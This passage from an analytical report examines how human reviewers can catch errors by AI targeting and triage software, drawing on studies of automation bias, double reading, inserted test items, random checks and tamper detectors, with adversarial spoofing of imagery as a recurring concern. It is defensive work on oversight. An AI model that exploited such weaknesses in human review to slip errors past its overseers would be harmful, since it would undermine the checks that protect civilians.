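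An analyst may be less likely to catch a planted entry than an outdated one. Software can warn about an outdated entry because of its old date, but a planted entry can be new, and an adversary who altered an existing record might remove the warning by giving the file a recent date. Alerts like those that commanders reportedly bypassed in Iran would then provide false reassurance, even if everyone followed them.

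A current photograph would help against both kinds of entry if a person examined it and the opponent had not altered the site to mislead them. Some opponents would do so. If analysts removed every target that appeared to be a school, an enemy could protect a missile site by painting a football pitch beside it. Cooper's testimony suggests how such a dispute might arise, although a nearby military site would not make a school a lawful target. An analyst's note should therefore stop the strike while someone investigates, using evidence other than the appearance of the yard. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

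Nobody can calculate the reviewers' catch rate from Minab, because the public does not know how many other entries were wrong or how many of those the reviewers removed. If the list had contained 20 wrong entries and reviewers had removed 19, they would have caught 95% of the errors. If it had contained 200 and they had removed 100, they would have caught half, and most of the remaining strikes might have hit empty buildings that no journalist investigated. Neither rate would apply to errors that an adversary deliberately induced.

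## Trials of ways to make review catch more errors

Researchers have tested several ways to help people catch a machine's errors, mostly on online volunteers doing invented tasks. The other participants were mainly radiologists and airport screeners. No adversary caused the errors in the trials below. Which procedure an agency chooses depends on the kind of error it wants to catch, because most procedures don't help analysts catch errors in items that triage never forwards to them.

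| Procedure | False alarm | Miss in an item the reviewer opens | Miss in an item nobody opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Can help | Can help | No effect |
| A second reviewer working separately | Can help | Can help | No effect |
| Explanations and confidence scores | Sometimes help | Rarely help, since there is no output to explain | No effect |
| Test items slipped into the work | Measure it | Measure it | Measure it only if inserted before triage |
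| Random checks of unflagged material | No effect | No effect | Can find it |
| A second kind of sensor | Can help | Can help | Can find it |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested an answer. Whenever it was wrong, it had overlooked the correct ingredient and named another one. Participants could still see the overlooked ingredient in the photograph, much as an analyst who opens an image can see a launcher that the AI failed to mark.

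Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. These three designs, known as cognitive forcing, push people to think before they accept an answer. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. With a forcing design they picked it 27% of the time, and with no AI at all 49%. Forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a delay.

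The paper concludes that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who do not. That was true of the full task, which required both spotting the right ingredient and choosing a replacement. On spotting the ingredient alone, both groups gained about 20 percentage points, so this result gives little reason to select reviewers by personality. People who liked a design better also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an agency that lets analysts vote on their review software could end up with the version that catches fewer errors.

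#### The cost in time

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) measured how long people take when they make their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by following written rules, and an AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time. In the second of two experiments, only some of the 316 participants saw timers on the screen.

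| Condition | Seconds per item | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice shown at once | 76 | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 79 | 36% |
| Timer, advice shown at once | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 55 | 44% |

With a timer, answering before seeing the advice made people less likely to follow poor advice but took a third longer. Without a timer, the differences could be due to chance.

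For a team with more items than it can review, that extra time may cancel the benefit. A reviewer who sees the AI's advice at once gets through 88 items an hour, and one who answers before seeing it gets through 65. If the AI is wrong on one item in ten, the first reviewer declines to follow about 3.6 wrong answers an hour and the second about 3.7, but the second reviews about a quarter fewer items. An agency that wants the higher catch rate on every item needs about a third more reviewers.

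It could instead reserve the method for difficult items. Among timed participants who tended to follow the AI too readily, answering first raised accuracy on hard questions from 55% to 70% but made little difference on easy ones, according to an exploratory analysis in the same paper.

In the first experiment, participants who had worked against a timer kept up the same pace in later blocks without one. Analysts who have spent a month approving targets quickly may likewise not slow down when the pressure eases.

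#### What happens when the reviewer then sees the advice

Reviewers who answer before seeing the AI's assessment make their first judgement without its influence, but they may abandon that judgement once they see it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people read witness testimony and rate the probability of a defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony. Among people who had not yet seen that assessment, 66% judged the case correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. When the first group then saw the assessment and could revise their answers, their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who had the assessment from the start. In a second experiment with 260 people, 31% of those who judged first got all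 three misleading cases right, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI's assessment first.

Only 25 of the 150 people in the first experiment adopted the AI's wrong answer. The published counts imply that another 67 chose "medium", which neither the AI nor the testimony supported. An analyst might similarly change "empty field" to "possible launcher", and a commander could read that as partial confirmation.

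One remedy is to record the reviewer's first judgement and send any disagreement with the AI to someone else, so that she cannot quietly replace her answer. Agudo and colleagues recommend an arrangement of this kind, in which the person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion and a third party settles any difference, but they did not test it.

Other results also suggest caution. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study also answered before seeing the advice, and still switched to some of the wrong advice.

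How sure people are before they see the advice may be part of the explanation. In a small analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. An analyst with a sharp photograph can form a firm view first, but the procedure cannot help someone who has only an English summary of a call, because she has nothing to judge until she reads it.

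### Two reviewers

A second reviewer can catch false alarms, and can catch misses in any image that both people open. In breast screening, two radiologists typically read each mammogram independently, and the clinic has a procedure for settling disagreements. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers saw the first reader's marks, so the results measure review that is not independent. The first reader was an AI in half of the 1,760 readings and a radiologist in the rest.

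| First reader's result | Readings | Wrong after the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 32 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 201 |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 13 |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | 55 |

The second readers corrected 213 errors and introduced 68. They corrected 49% of the false alarms but only 38% of the misses, which fits the earlier evidence that people notice a wrong mark more easily than a missing one. They rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms caused by coarse calcium deposits but only 21% of those caused by benign masses. Some false alarms are evidently much harder to dismiss than others, and an opponent would try to cause the kinds that reviewers have trouble dismissing.

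Second readers in this study corrected an error in 19.1% of the AI's readings when they knew that the first reader was an AI, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. Telling them took almost no time. Senior Israeli commanders reportedly did not know whether the recommendations they received came from an AI.

Separate review should do better, but how much better depends on whether the two analysts make the same mistakes. Suppose each analyst rejects 70% of 40 false launchers, and the agency discards any launcher that either of them rejects. If their errors are independent, fewer than 4 false launchers survive, compared with 12 after a single review. At the "high" level of dependence in the nuclear engineers' method, about 8 survive. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, similarly notes that settling disagreements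 can correct an AI's errors only if the human readers do not share them. The second analyst should get the photograph without the software's boxes or the first analyst's report, so that errors do not spread.

Double reading takes roughly twice the analyst time, plus the time to settle disagreements. Using software as one of the two readers saves some of this time but may add disagreements. In the breast-screening study, second readers disagreed with about 20% of the AI's readings and 7% of the radiologists'.

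### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation accompanies something the software has reported, so it mainly helps reviewers catch false alarms and wrong labels. It may also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the participants who were right only 8% of the time all had explanations, including a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. A careful reader could have noticed that the list omitted an ingredient. The researchers suggest that people seldom evaluate each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

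Explanations seem to help people catch AI errors when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only if checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) explains such results by proposing that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit when they choose whether to rely on the AI. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. They were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and even less likely with full explanations. Both tasks have answers that a person can verify step by step.

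An analyst could quickly check the software's label for a vehicle if the software put the new photograph beside an older one and marked what had changed. Checking a claim that the vehicle "has the features of a launcher" would take as long as identifying the vehicle from scratch. Linking each line of an intercepted call's summary to the matching audio would save a linguist time but would not help a reader who does not know the language.

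Changing the display can also make people more suspicious of an AI's advice without making them better at judging it. In a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied the detail and form of the advice. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, rejecting a correct answer in 20.8% of all trials and a wrong one in 9.7%. The displays changed how often participants followed the AI (their decision threshold, in signal detection theory) but not how well they told good advice from bad (their sensitivity). A display that made analysts more suspicious in this way would help them catch more invented launchers, but they would also reject more real ones.

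There is less evidence that showing the AI's uncertainty helps. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, one group saw a percentage whenever the AI was unsure, and did no better than the group given only explanations. An adversary could make such a number misleading, since image models have labelled meaningless patterns as everyday objects with high confidence. If an agency saves careful review for low-confidence outputs, an opponent has a reason to cause errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

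General warnings are cheaper than redesigned displays. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made non-experts in a simulated medical task less likely to absorb an AI's bias. It found no evidence that the warning's effect depended on whether the AI raised false alarms or missed things. However, teaching participants about automation bias did not detectably reduce errors of omission in Skitka's study, so a warning may not make analysts search unmarked parts of an image.

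### Test items slipped into the work

Airports routinely test their screeners while they work. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener learns immediately that it was a test, then examines the bag again. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 such tests on 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Test items appeared in 2.9% of bags, so the tests took little time.

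The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of those hidden in baggage. Screeners who scored higher on the inserted images also did better in these covert tests, with a score one standard deviation higher corresponding to a detection rate of roughly 85% instead of 79%. However, the inserted images were easier, so the scores overstated how many real threats a screener would find. Scores also rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the recurring images.

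The study supports using inserted items to measure detection, but it did not test whether they improve detection. They might do so by making targets less rare, but Buser and colleagues note that a screener who learns that a bag contains no test item may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

An intelligence agency would need a long time to measure individual analysts this way. At the airport, about 100 tests per person gave a rough ranking, and about 200 were needed for a score fair enough to have consequences. In the earlier example, ten analysts together review 140 flagged tiles a day. At the airport's testing rate, they would see about four tests a day between them, and each analyst would take about 250 days to reach 100. The team as a whole would reach 100 in 25 days, which would be enough to estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points.

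The error that a test item measures depends on the stage at which the agency inserts it. The agency can put a false box in an analyst's queue to test whether she rejects false alarms, or an unboxed launcher in a tile she opens to test whether she notices misses. To measure misses that no analyst sees, the agency has to insert the launcher before triage and count how often it reaches an analyst. An unaltered launcher tests only for ordinary errors, so some items should carry the kind of alteration an opponent might use.

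In intelligence work, unlike at an airport, a test item can leave a false entry in the agency's database. This happens if an analyst reports an invented launcher and nobody withdraws the report. The system therefore needs to remove each test item automatically before the report goes any further.

### Reaching items that triage never forwards

To find a launcher in a tile that triage has discarded, an agency has to open some tiles regardless of what the software reported, or use other evidence to identify the right tile.

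Random checks can reveal an attack because the opponent cannot predict which tiles analysts will open, and the checks do not depend on the software that the opponent has fooled. As calculated earlier, a 2% sample is likely to reveal a large or repeated attack but recovers very few of the hidden launchers.

A second kind of sensor can help analysts find many more hidden launchers than random checks do. In an invented example, an opponent hides 40 launchers from photographic software. Radar software detects half of them and also flags 1% of the 9,900 empty tiles, so analysts receive 20 hidden launchers and 99 empty tiles. If they recognise 80% of the launchers, they find 16, while a random check of 199 tiles finds fewer than one on average. The advantage shrinks if the opponent has also prepared for radar.

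The rule for combining the sensors matters as much as the second sensor. If the software forwards a tile only when both sensors detect something, analysts get fewer false alarms, but an opponent can hide a launcher by fooling either one. If it forwards a tile when either sensor detects something, the opponent has to fool both to hide a launcher but can create a false detection by fooling just one. An agency more worried about hidden launchers than fake ones should therefore use the second rule and accept the extra work for analysts.

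Both kinds of safeguard are already used outside intelligence. Nuclear inspectors take random samples, and the airport's covert tests send real objects through the real process. Armed forces already combine cameras, radar and intercepted signals, but a second source helps reveal what an opponent is hiding only if it reaches someone by a route the opponent has not compromised. Agencies publish little about their procedures, so it is uncertain whether any regularly reviews a random sample of what its triage software discards.

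### Warnings that an input may be altered

Software that looks for signs of tampering can flag items for analysts to examine more closely. If it runs before triage, it can also show them a tile they would otherwise miss. Its usefulness depends heavily on how often it is wrong. *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* (Huegli, 2021) describes a "cry-wolf effect" in airport screening, where operators who get many false alarms may start to ignore alarms.

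Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered tiles and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On a day when an opponent has altered 40 of 10,000 tiles, the detector gives 36 correct warnings and about 100 false ones, and checking all 136 would be worthwhile. But if an attack happens only one day in a hundred, about one warning in 280 is correct over the whole period, and analysts would have good reason to stop reading the warnings.

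The daily total is more informative than any single warning. With no attack, the detector gives about 100 warnings a day, usually between 80 and 120. A total of 136 would be very unusual and could prompt the agency to check that day's material more carefully. An attack on five tiles adds only four or five warnings, too few to stand out in the total. An opponent who knows how the detector works may also design alterations that avoid it.

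### Tests by defence agencies

Defence agencies have mostly studied attacks on AI separately from human error. The Pentagon's DARPA worked on defences against adversarial inputs in its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme. A later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses. Public descriptions of both programmes focus on the AI systems, and it is unclear whether analysts take part.

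The US Air Force study of radar images tested military analysts, but the researchers placed the errors at random. A British defence laboratory funded the experiment with real and generated faces, which tested ordinary people's reliance on AI. To test review under attack, researchers would have to alter the material, pass it through the software, give the results to analysts with their normal workload and count the errors that remained.

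### Giving a doubt the power to stop an action

The analyst who identified the school in Minab had no mechanism like the one airport screeners have. When a screener reports a suspicious bag that is not a test, someone searches it or checks it for traces of explosives before it goes on the aircraft, and the screener does not have to convince a superior first.

A reviewer's doubt should start a check rather than cancel the action, because reviewers are often wrong when they disagree with a machine. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, two out of three overrides rejected correct advice. If every objection permanently removed a target, commanders would lose many valid targets and would probably start to discount objections, much as screeners discount false alarms. A temporary hold limits this problem if someone with access to fresh evidence has to resolve it promptly.

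The hold also needs a rule for what happens when time runs out. If the strike goes ahead by default, a hurried commander can defeat the check by leaving it unstaffed. If the target stays off the list until a named person clears it, the people who want the strike bear the delay, so they have a reason to provide enough reviewers. An agency can rehearse this by planting a known error in a practice target list and timing how long an analyst's objection takes to reach the officer who can remove the target.
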